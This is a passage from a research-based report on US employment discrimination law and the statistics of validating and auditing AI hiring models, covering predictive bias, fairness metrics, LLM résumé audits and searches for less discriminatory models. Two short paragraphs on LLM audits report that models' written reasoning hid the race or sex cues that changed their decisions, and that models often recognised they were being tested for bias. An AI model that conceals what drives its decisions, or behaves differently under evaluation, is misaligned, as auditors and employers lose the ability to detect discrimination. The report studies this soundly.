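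When b₃ is not zero, the direction of the prediction error can depend on the score. With b₂ at +10 and b₃ at −0.2, the white agents' line underpredicts Black agents' ratings by two points at a score of 40, is right at 50 and overpredicts by two points at 60. The analyst should calculate the gap near the cutoff, because b₂ alone gives the gap at a score of zero, which the company may never see.

Most older studies of conventional tests found small differences in prediction, usually overprediction for Black students. A large College Board study of students who entered college between 2006 and 2008 found the same for grades. This surprises many people, who expect a test to underpredict the performance of a group that scores lower on it.

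Inconsistent measurement can make a score overpredict performance for the lower-scoring group. Suppose performance depends only on a skill, two groups differ by 10 points on it, and each point of skill adds 0.5 to the performance rating. The groups' average ratings then differ by 5 points. If the score measures the skill with a reliability of 0.80, the regression predicts only 0.4 rating points for each point of score. People from the two groups with equal scores will still differ by an average of 5 − (0.4 × 10) = 1 rating point, so the score overpredicts for the lower-scoring group. At a reliability of 0.50, the difference is 2.5 points. An employer that relies on a language model's inconsistent ratings could therefore find overprediction that is not caused by how the model treats race. Leaving out a job-related skill on which the groups differ can have the same effect.

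Researchers still disagree about how common underprediction is. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 305 samples, Berry and colleagues concluded that cognitive tests can often be expected to underpredict the performance of Hispanic applicants. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry used 119 studies of one government test battery and concluded that tests overpredict it, depending on the statistical corrections. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, much of the dispute is about whether to correct for range restriction. The gap in test scores was 0.83 standard deviations in the 2020 paper and 0.76 in the 2023 paper. If scores correlate 0.30 with performance, the predicted performance gaps are 0.25 and 0.23 standard deviations. When the actual performance gap is close to these predictions, a small change in method can switch the result between underprediction and overprediction.

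Real selection systems also combine several measures, such as a résumé score, an interview and a test. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* extends research on predictive bias from single predictors to whole systems, which is closer to what employers using such systems need to know.

### Small samples and biased ratings

An employer can easily miss differential prediction. Suppose it has 160 white and 40 Black employees in a job, and the true correlation between scores and performance is 0.30 for white employees and 0.10 for Black employees. A study of that size would detect the difference only about 21% of the time. A study of 1,600 white and 400 Black employees would detect it about 96% of the time.

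Testing each group's correlation for significance separately is a poor way to compare the groups. At the smaller employer, a correlation of 0.20 in both groups would be significant for the white employees but not for the smaller number of Black employees, even though the score predicts equally well for both.

Aguinis and two colleagues found another weakness in the regression test when they ran a very large simulation in 2010. The test tends to miss differences in slope and to show overprediction for minority groups where there may be none. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest fitting three equations (one that ignores group, one with b₂, and one with both b₂ and b₃) and checking which best predicts outcomes for people whose data were not used in the fitting. In college admissions data with about 30,000 Black, 36,000 Latino and 300,000 white students, they found differences in both intercepts and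 slopes. Machine-learning developers already compare models on new data, so they could easily adopt this method.

More data won't correct a biased performance measure. If supervisors rate Black agents four points too low, b₂ will be −4 even when Black agents work as well as other agents with the same score. The company would conclude that its score overpredicts Black applicants' performance, when the error is in the ratings.

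Machine learning makes this problem worse. A model fitted to those ratings will use any information that helps to reproduce them. If postcodes or college names reveal race, the model can reduce its errors by giving Black applicants lower scores. Its scores would then predict the biased ratings equally well for both groups, and b₂ would be near zero. The model would pass Cleary's test even though it had more adverse impact than before. A company should therefore repeat the test with a measure that supervisors don't control, such as the share of customers who have to call back about the same problem.

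In 2022, Landers and colleagues examined whether a game-based measure of cognitive ability showed differential prediction by race and gender similar to that of a conventional test. They used an academic sample, so an employer would still need to run the same analysis with job performance. The correlation of 0.24 in HireVue's five organisations also doesn't show whether a score predicts equally well for every group, because it was calculated for all groups combined.

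### Why fairness measures conflict

Computer scientists usually judge a model's fairness by one of three comparisons. Selection rates are equal when the same share of each group passes, which is the comparison used in the four-fifths rule. Error rates are equal when the model rejects the same share of each group's capable applicants and accepts the same share of each group's unsuitable ones. Scores are calibrated when people with the same score are equally likely to succeed, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no outcome, calibration is close to what Cleary's test examines.

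Psychologists proposed several of these ideas in the early 1970s. In 1973, Nancy Cole argued that people who can do the job should have the same chance of being selected, whichever group they belong to.

Except in special cases, no score can satisfy all three. Suppose an employer accepts everyone with a high score and rejects everyone with a low one. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed in the job, so the score is calibrated:

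| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all accepted | 50, of whom 40 would succeed | 20, of whom 16 would succeed |
| Low scorers, all rejected | 50, of whom 10 would succeed | 80, of whom 16 would succeed |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Capable applicants rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

A capable applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from group A, although a given score means the same thing in both groups. To reduce the rejection rate for group B's capable applicants to 20%, the employer would have to accept 48 of the group's low scorers. It would then accept 62% of group B's unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's. If the employer instead accepted 30 of those low scorers to equalise the selection rates, 44% of the people it accepted from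 group B would succeed, compared with 80% from group A.

A better model would shrink these gaps but not remove them. Let *p* be the share of a group that could do the job, *t* the share of capable applicants accepted and *f* the share of unsuitable applicants accepted. Then:

share of accepted applicants who succeed = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* ]

With *t* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.20 in both groups, this gives a success rate of 80% for group A, where *p* is 0.50, and 65% for group B, where *p* is 0.32. When *p* differs between the groups, equal error rates lead to unequal success rates unless the model accepts no unsuitable applicants. A lottery equalises selection rates and error rates, but only because it ignores ability.

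The Guidelines use two of the three comparisons, at different stages. Selection rates determine whether an employer has to produce evidence, and the relation between scores and performance determines whether the procedure is unfair. Error rates have no formal role, so a vendor that advertises equal error rates may have achieved something useful but has not settled either question.

All of these calculations also take the record of who succeeded as accurate, which supervisors' ratings may not be.

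### What swapping names can test

Most research on language models and discrimination in hiring uses no data on job performance. Researchers take a résumé, change only the name or another sign of race or sex, and see whether the model's answer changes. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to employers. In the best-known experiment, which Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

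A name swap tests whether a model treats otherwise identical candidates the same. If it doesn't, an applicant may have evidence of disparate treatment, which is a different legal claim from disparate impact. The swap can't test validity, because fictitious applicants never do the job, and even a lottery, which predicts nothing about performance, would pass. It doesn't measure adverse impact either. The call centre's model isn't given names, so it would pass, but the points it deducts for short-lived jobs could still produce an impact ratio of 0.70. Conversely, a model that advances 30% of résumés with white names and 28% of the same résumés with Black names treats people unequally, but its impact ratio is 0.93.

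The audit that drew the most attention is now mainly of historical interest. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn a job description and a résumé into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of the comparisons, a figure that measures how consistently the gap appeared, not its size. Résumé length and name frequency also affected the results.

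The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) described the three systems as state-of-the-art large language models. They are language models, but the study used them only to match résumés with job descriptions, so the findings are weak evidence of how a chatbot would rate résumés for a recruiter.

Chat models have since shown a different pattern. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview each candidate. With a simple prompt, race and sex made almost no difference. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open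 model, grew from 2 points to 11.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Models also favoured résumés that mentioned a historically Black college, so the effect did not require names.

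Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and they found no acknowledgement of either in its reasoning.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest of these comparisons, testing 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced profiles with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

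Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations and think that developers' efforts to train out bias may explain it. That is plausible, but the older generation consists of only one model, and the later models differ a lot from one another. A small Llama model had the 3.01-point gap, while a larger one released four months later had almost none.

The most careful audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less difference between groups. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference barely distinguishable from zero before correction. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between groups was 0.2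 percentage points.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from limited precision. Qwen3.5-397B appears in both of the last two audits. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error for shortlisting runs from −0.5 to +0.2 points, but it covers all five models combined. One of them could therefore have a gap of a full point without contradicting their result. They also used only 12 base résumés for hiring.

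Scores can also depend on how a candidate's race or sex is indicated. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models and found lower scores for women when a job advertisement used assertive, achievement-oriented language, and lower scores for non-white candidates when it contained coded hints of exclusion. The effects on non-white candidates were large, at 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. But the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which few real résumés contain.

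*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) keeps the work history identical and changes the name, title, pronouns, an opening adjective, an affiliation and phrases about leadership and colleagues. A model is more likely to detect this many cues than a name alone. But a word like "strong" also describes the candidate's quality, so a difference in scores need not be due to sex.

The result of a bias audit can depend on which résumés it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a male or female name than with no name, and a Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none. An audit that compared only men with women could miss both effects. They would matter to an employer that removes names from only some applications.

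Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical résumés under names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also ranked résumés equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may mean only that the candidates were equally good. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of résumés that varied in quality, where the models rarely mentioned a test unprompted. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest racial difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that order mattered more.

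Auditors can also make mistakes. In one part of the same study, rewording the instructions seemed to change the racial gap by 0.32 rating points. But the Black and white names in that part had been attached to different résumés, and when the researchers corrected for this, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

An employer can't tell from these results what its own tool would do with its own advertisements, instructions and cutoff. If the call centre switched to a language model that reads whole résumés, including names, it could test the model on the 2,000 past agents' applications. The company could score each file with the model, swap the names, score the files again and count how many people cross the cutoff in each direction. Supervisors have already rated those agents, so the company could also run Cleary's test on the scores from the unaltered files.

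## Must an employer look for a less discriminatory model, and may it adjust one?

Suppose the call centre asks its vendor for a second model. The first predicts supervisors' ratings with a validity coefficient of 0.30 and has an impact ratio of 0.72 for Black applicants. The second has a validity coefficient of 0.29 and an impact ratio of 0.83, so it has much less adverse impact and predicts almost as well. Nobody would have known that such a model was possible if the vendor had built only the first.

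### Who has to look

Section 3B of the Guidelines makes the employer responsible for looking for less discriminatory alternatives. When the EEOC expects a validity study, it expects the employer to investigate, as part of that study, suitable alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible. These include other procedures and other ways of using the same procedure, such as a pass mark instead of a ranking. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

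An employer that has made a reasonable effort to learn of alternatives and has shown that its own procedure is valid can keep using it until it is due for review. If someone then shows the employer an alternative with evidence of less adverse impact and substantial evidence of validity for the same job, the employer should investigate it.

Under Title VII, the plaintiff must show a less discriminatory alternative that the employer "refuses to adopt". Read literally, this makes it safer for an employer not to look for one, because an employer that never looked can say that it never refused anything. Courts also reject hypothetical alternatives. Plaintiffs need evidence that the alternative would reduce the disparity, but they seldom have the vendor's data or the means to build a rival model.

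Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that part of this burden should move to the employer. An employer already has to prove that its practice is consistent with business necessity. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact, so the employer should have to show that it searched.

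The proposal has some precedent. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative, and another court still treated this as part of the employer's burden in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006). But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 puts alternatives in a separate clause and gives the plaintiff the burden of proving them. The proposal is therefore more convincing as an argument for changing the law than as a description of it.

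Lenders have had more practice than employers at looking for less discriminatory models, because bank regulators examine their models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, found that lenders have a minimum set of practices for preventing discrimination that is largely absent in other fields. Their methods of searching for less discriminatory models vary widely.

### Why there is more than one good model

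In 1978 an alternative usually meant a different method, such as an interview in place of a written test. With machine learning, running the same training program again can produce an alternative. Training involves random choices, such as which records the program learns from and in what order, so each run can produce different weights. Researchers call it model multiplicity when many models predict about equally well but select different people.

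Multiplicity is possible because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose two models each misjudge 20 of 100 applicants. The first wrongly rejects 12 capable women, while the second wrongly rejects six capable women and six capable men. Their other eight mistakes are the same. The models are equally accurate, but the second selects more women. A score with a validity of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance, so models with that validity can differ greatly in which applicants they misjudge.

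Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how much room there is for a less discriminatory model. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of capable applicants it accepts minus the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts, with the second share multiplied by a weight the employer can choose.

In the example used earlier to discuss fairness measures, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 32 of the 100 in group B could do the job. With equal weights, a perfect model accepts those 82 people and has a usefulness of 1. Equalising the selection rates with the smallest loss of usefulness means also accepting 18 unsuitable people from group B, which lowers usefulness to about 0.85. The imperfect score in that example had a usefulness of only 0.56, so some rule with equal selection rates would serve the employer at least as well as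 that score.

An employer can't use this result to find the rule, because the calculation assumes that the employer already knows who would succeed. But the result does undercut an employer's claim that a disparity was mathematically unavoidable, since that claim holds only for models far more accurate than any used in hiring.

### A search, step by step

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address a common complaint about these searches, that they could go on forever. Their method retrains a model repeatedly and calculates when to stop. The call centre's vendor could use it like this:

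1. The vendor fixes its training procedure, the lowest validity it will accept (say 0.29) and the smallest expected improvement that makes another run worthwhile (say 0.1 percentage points off the gap in pass rates).
2. It trains a model on a random part of the records, tests it on the rest, and discards it if its validity is below 0.29.
3. It measures the gap in pass rates and keeps the model with the smallest gap so far.
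4. It calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from one more run.
5. If the limit is below 0.1 points, it stops. Otherwise it trains another model.

The fourth step uses a formula for the chance that the next model will beat the best of the *t* models so far. With 95% confidence, that chance is at most:

1 − [(*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

The vendor multiplies this chance by the smallest gap it has found, since no model can reduce the gap by more than that. After 60 models the chance is at most 11%, so if the smallest gap is 5 points, the expected reduction from another run is at most about 0.6 points. If the smallest gap is still 5 points after 500 models, the limit is about 0.09 points, and the vendor can stop, with a record to show a court.

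Hays and colleagues tried this on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The models often differed by about 20% in disparity but usually by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. The computing for roughly four million models cost about $165.

Each training set came from a sample of only 3,000 records, though, and Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less when trained on more data. The call centre's 2,000 past agents are closer in number to that sample than a large bank's records would be. The rule also assumes that the vendor doesn't change its approach in response to earlier results, but developers normally do.

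### How much of the improvement is luck?

Luck partly explains the smallest gap among many models, just as it explained the best result among the 50 worthless models. With the call centre's 400 white and 200 Black applicants, chance typically moves the gap in pass rates by nearly 4 points. If 60 models all had a true gap of 9 points and their chance errors were unrelated, the best would appear to have a gap of about half a point. Luck usually matters less than in this example, because models trained on the same records make similar choices. The remedy is again to test the chosen model on new people.

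In an experiment, Laufer and colleagues compared up to 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and checked it on another set. For predicting who earned over $50,000, the gap fell by 4.5 points compared with the average model when they used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. It fell by only about 1 point for random forests, which combine many such trees, but the forests' usefulness rose slightly. On a much smaller set of credit records, they found no reliable improvement.

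The chosen random forest had the smallest gap among new people only 30% to 37% of the time. An employer searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves to have a smaller gap, so a record of that rejection shouldn't count as proof of bad faith.

Retraining also finds only the models that the training procedure happens to produce. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search directly for the weighted sum with the smallest disparity, while limiting how many good borrowers it rejects and how many bad ones it accepts. Their software either returns a better model or proves that no weighted sum meets the limits on the data supplied. A lender could use such a proof in its defence, but the proof would not rule out a better model that is more complex or uses different inputs.

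In 18 audits on three public datasets, the method found a less discriminatory model every time, and the improvement held up on new data in 15. Every audit measured disparity as the gap between groups in how often the model rejected people it should have approved. In the standard audit of one credit dataset, which compared people with short and long credit histories, that gap fell from 13.9% to 3.3%. An employer worried about adverse impact would have to set the method to compare selection rates instead.

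By the time a dispute reaches court, there may be no fresh data left to test an alternative model fairly. A plaintiff could write a rule that accepts every past agent with a good rating and the same share of each group's recent applicants. That rule would look perfect on the existing data but be useless for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate as the employer's model, with significantly less disparity, and be wary of one that is much more complex.

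Two models may look identical until thousands of people have applied. The later data could be a good reason to switch models without showing that the employer's original choice was bad.

### Is a validity of 0.29 as good as 0.30?

The loss of 0.01 is too small for the call centre to measure. If the two models' scores correlate 0.90 and the company tests both on all 2,000 past agents, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.02. The company would need about 14,000 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.01.

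The company would also lose little by using the second model. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the company accepts the top quarter of applicants, those chosen by the first model would average about 0.13 points higher than those chosen by the second. If 30% of the 400 white applicants pass under either model, about 43 of the 200 Black applicants pass under the first and 50 under the second.

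Whether this makes the models equally effective in law depends on the court. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024), the longer version of the article on the duty to search, found that some courts require an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while others accept a comparably effective one. Congress caused much of the confusion in 1991 by defining an alternative practice according to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The Supreme Court had not settled by that date how effective an alternative had to be.

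Under the Guidelines, a model with a validity of 0.29 is almost certainly "substantially equally valid" to one with a validity of 0.30. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would let an employer reject any alternative whose effectiveness or cost is reasonably debatable. Even under that opinion, the call centre would have to explain why a difference it can't detect matters to its business.

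In 2021, a federal housing regulator gave lenders a similar example, in which a factor caused a large disparity but only marginally improved a model's predictions. The regulator said the model without that factor would be a less discriminatory alternative, and continuing to use the factor would be a violation. The alternative doesn't have to pass the four-fifths rule, because a model with an impact ratio of 0.78 still has less adverse impact than one with a ratio of 0.72.

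The lender Upstart cooperated with an independent monitor that looked for alternatives to its loan model, but the two still disagreed. The monitor tried every combination of the existing inputs, adjusted the model's settings, and treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the original's margin of uncertainty. It found several equivalent alternatives. Black and colleagues report that Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

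The monitor's test is too easy to pass when data are scarce. With 400 agents, a validity of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so a model with a validity of 0.22 would count as equivalent. The employer should also estimate how much performance it would lose by using the less valid model.

Cost is also disputed. Courts have rejected alternatives that were expensive and might not have reduced the disparity, but the court in *Lorillard* said that avoiding the expense of change does not justify an otherwise unlawful practice. The EEOC said in a decision from the same year that an employer should bear more expense when the impact is larger. Retraining a model costs very little by that standard, though collecting new performance data might not.

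### The older trade-off between validity and diversity

Personnel psychologists had a version of this problem long before machine learning, which they call the validity–diversity trade-off. Cognitive tests usually have large gaps between Black and white applicants' average scores, and structured interviews have much smaller ones. Suppose an employer combines an interview with a validity of 0.42 and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with a test that has a validity of 0.31 and a gap of 0.8. If the two correlate 0.30 and the employer passes 30% of white applicants, the results are:

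| Weight on the test | Validity | Gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 36% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

An employer that weights the two equally can reduce the test's weight from 50% to 20%, keep the same validity and raise the impact ratio from 0.42 to 0.62. A weighting is Pareto-optimal if the employer can't improve validity or the gap without making the other worse. Here, the Pareto-optimal weightings are those that give the test a weight of 36% or less. In 2007, the psychologists De Corte, Lievens and Sackett proposed choosing selection weights this way. The employer still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal weightings and check the weights on new people, as with any weights fitted to data.

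To close the gap completely, the employer would have to subtract points for correct answers on the test. Validity would fall to 0.36, and the employer would struggle to explain the scoring.

A machine-learning developer can build the trade-off into training by minimising:

prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

If λ is zero, the program optimizes only for accurate predictions. A higher λ allows more error in order to reduce the gap. In the example above, raising λ would lower the test's weight below 36%.

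In 2023, Rottman and colleagues tested such a penalty on recorded video interviews, and also tried removing inputs that both widened the gap and reduced validity. Both methods reduced group differences while maintaining validity, and the penalty worked better. This is plausible for interviews, because a model that uses thousands of words can often replace one with another that carries similar information. An employer with one test and one interview has far fewer choices. Liff and Mondragon, who worked on the 2024 study of HireVue's product, also worked on this one, so the same caution applies.

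### What section 703(l) and *Ricci* forbid

A penalty changes everyone's scores by the same formula, unlike race norming, which reports scores as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group. The US Employment Service did this with some test scores in the 1980s, and Congress banned it in 1991 in section 703(l) of Title VII. Under that section, employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

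The call centre therefore can't add three points to every Black applicant's score or use a cutoff of 57 for Black applicants and 60 for everyone else. Using race as an input to the model would have much the same effect. An employer would be unwise to rely on any vendor's argument that a résumé score is not a "test".

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued New Haven, Connecticut, after the city threw out the results of its exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 38% of Black candidates passed, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for an immediate promotion to either rank.

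The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. An employer may take such a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The difference in pass rates was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or it had refused an equally valid alternative.

The Court said in its ruling that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for people of every race. But it found no evidence that giving the oral part of New Haven's exams a weight of 70% instead of 40% would be equally valid, and it said that changing the formula after the exams could well have violated section 703(l).

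### Two readings for people who build models

On the permissive reading, an employer may choose or build a model with its racial effects in mind, as long as it scores every applicant by the same rule. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual based on race. In their view, this distinguishes the comparison from the admissions preferences that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023. Congress also made employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it is hard to believe that the same statute forbids them to adopt one.

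*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a decision by the federal appeals court in New York, supports this view. The county gave police applicants a 25-part exam but scored only nine parts, chosen to reduce adverse impact while keeping the exam valid. The court upheld this because the county scored everyone the same way, and it found no violation of section 703(l). But the county chose the parts after people had taken the exam, so the case has been harder to rely on since *Ricci*.

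Suppose the company replaces the call centre's first model with the second only to improve the impact ratio, and a white applicant who passes under the first fails under the second. On the strict reading, that applicant can say that the company's reason was race. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's June opinion, takes this position, treating even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It also cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection as everyone else.

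The two readings lead to different conclusions about four common techniques:

| Technique | Best case for allowing it | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an input, such as short-lived jobs | The employer stops using a fact about everyone, as it might drop an interview question | It would have kept a useful input but for the racial result |
| Reweighting data so that Black agents' records count for more | This can correct a training sample with too few Black agents, and no applicant's race enters the score | The vendor gives records different weights because of race |
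| Penalising group gaps in training | One formula applies to everyone, and the vendor fixes it before anyone applies | The formula exists to shift groups' scores, so it does indirectly what section 703(l) forbids |
| Choosing among finished models | The vendor built each model without using race, and all of them predict well enough | People lose places because the employer preferred one racial outcome |

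The permissive reading is strongest for choosing among finished models, because nobody has altered a score and the employer can give a job-related reason for its choice. Dropping an input is nearly as easy to defend if the input adds little to validity. Penalised training is riskier, particularly if the vendor sets a target ratio and keeps raising λ until the model reaches it. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

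The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the statute's third step. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact can support an inference of discrimination. If so, adopting that alternative can't always be discrimination too. A defender of the strict reading could answer that the employer must first have strong evidence that it would lose a lawsuit, as *Ricci* requires. But an employer that has just validated its first model will rarely have that evidence.

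The call centre would have a stronger legal defence if it compared both models before scoring any applicants and kept the evidence that they predict about equally well. If it scored this season's applicants with the first model, saw who had passed and then switched, the applicants who lost their places could make much the same argument as the New Haven firefighters.

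## Who must hold the evidence when a vendor supplies the score, and is a bias audit enough?

The vendor holds most of the evidence the call centre would need to defend its choice of model. The vendor knows the weights, how it cleaned the records and which models it tried and dropped. The call centre may have only a login and a sales brochure. Under the Guidelines, though, the call centre is expected to produce the evidence if an agency investigates.

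### The buyer's responsibility

Under Section 7A, test publishers have a professional obligation to supply evidence of validity, but the EEOC used the same section to warn employers that they are responsible for compliance. Before buying a score, an employer should check that someone has gathered the evidence and that the vendor will provide it when needed. A vendor can go out of business years before a rejected applicant's case reaches a judge.

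An employer that hires through a recruitment firm also remains responsible, though the firm can be responsible too. Under section 10, an employment agency that devises a selection procedure at an employer's request should follow the Guidelines itself, even if the employer asked for less. If it administers a procedure that someone else devised, it should keep evidence of the procedure's impact.

Software vendors are harder to classify. In 1978 a publisher typically sold the test and the employer gave it, but a vendor's software may now score and reject applicants on the vendor's own servers. In 1979 the EEOC answered a related question about college placement offices. An office that refers some students to an employer and rejects others falls under the Guidelines, but one that refers every interested student does not. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software rejects applicants could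 be a user of the score as well as its seller, while a vendor that only stores applications would not be a user.

### Relying on someone else's study

An employer can borrow a vendor's or another employer's criterion-related study under section 7B only if it has clear evidence of validity, job analyses showing that the work in the two jobs matches, and evidence on fairness. Even then, it can't rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly.

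Suppose the vendor offers the call centre a study of 1,500 agents at an insurer, in which scores correlated 0.22 with supervisors' ratings. The correlation is clearly statistically significant, but the call centre still needs a job analysis from each company to compare the work, because agents who take details of car accidents and agents who sell broadband may both have "customer service" in their job titles. The evidence on fairness depends on who worked at the insurer. If only 30 of the 1,500 agents were Black, the correlation among them would have a margin of error of about 0.35, too wide to show whether the score predicts equally well for Black agents.

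If the call centre relies provisionally on a study that didn't examine fairness, it has to stop if research elsewhere shows that the score is unfair, and it has to do its own fairness study once it has enough staff.

### One model for many employers

Section 8 encourages employers to cooperate on validity studies and on the search for less discriminatory alternatives. If a joint study meets the technical standards, a participant needs no separate local evidence unless something about its own situation is likely to affect validity significantly.

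A pooled study suits a vendor that sells one unchanging model to many similar employers. A study of 60 agents at one call centre will usually miss a true correlation of 0.20, but a study of 600 agents across ten such companies would almost certainly detect it. The pooled study would also have a better chance of detecting differential prediction, which none of the companies could study alone.

The analyst should calculate the correlation within each company and then average the results. Suppose a score is worthless within each of two companies, but one company's agents average one standard deviation higher on the score and its supervisors rate one standard deviation more generously. Pooling all the agents would produce a correlation of 0.20.

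Many vendors tune a model to each client's data, which makes it much harder to borrow validity evidence from another client. Two clients may use different weights under the same product name, and a study of one set of weights does not cover the other. The vendor could study the part of the model that all clients share, then check each tuned version on that client's staff. It could also show that models built in the same way for 30 earlier clients all predicted performance about equally well in new data. A psychologist working from the Principles might find that persuasive, but the Guidelines have no clear place for it, because section 7 concerns evidence about a particular procedure rather than a method of building procedures.

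### What a vendor can keep secret

A vendor's trade secrets need not prevent a criterion-related study. To calculate a validity coefficient, the call centre needs scores, performance records and an assurance that the vendor did not change the model during the study, but it does not need the model's weights.

Secrecy causes more trouble for other parts of the evidence. The call centre can't argue that a score samples the job if it doesn't know what goes into the score. It also can't tell whether the vendor tested the model on the same agents used to build it. It can't describe the model's weights in its validity report either, and an employer that signed a contract letting the vendor withhold them would struggle to claim that they were unavailable for reasons beyond its control.

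A sensible contract would allow the confidential expert review suggested in the comment on Standard 4.19. It would also require the vendor to keep old versions of the model and to supply records and a witness if someone sues. A small employer has little power to negotiate such terms with a large vendor, but it can choose a vendor that already offers them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and got none of them. He sent one application, for a customer service job, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, from which software could infer his race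 and approximate age. He claimed disparate impact by race, age and disability, and intentional discrimination by race and age.

Workday argued that the discrimination statutes didn't cover it as a software vendor. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him.

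The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let the main claims proceed. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The court held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries out that function.

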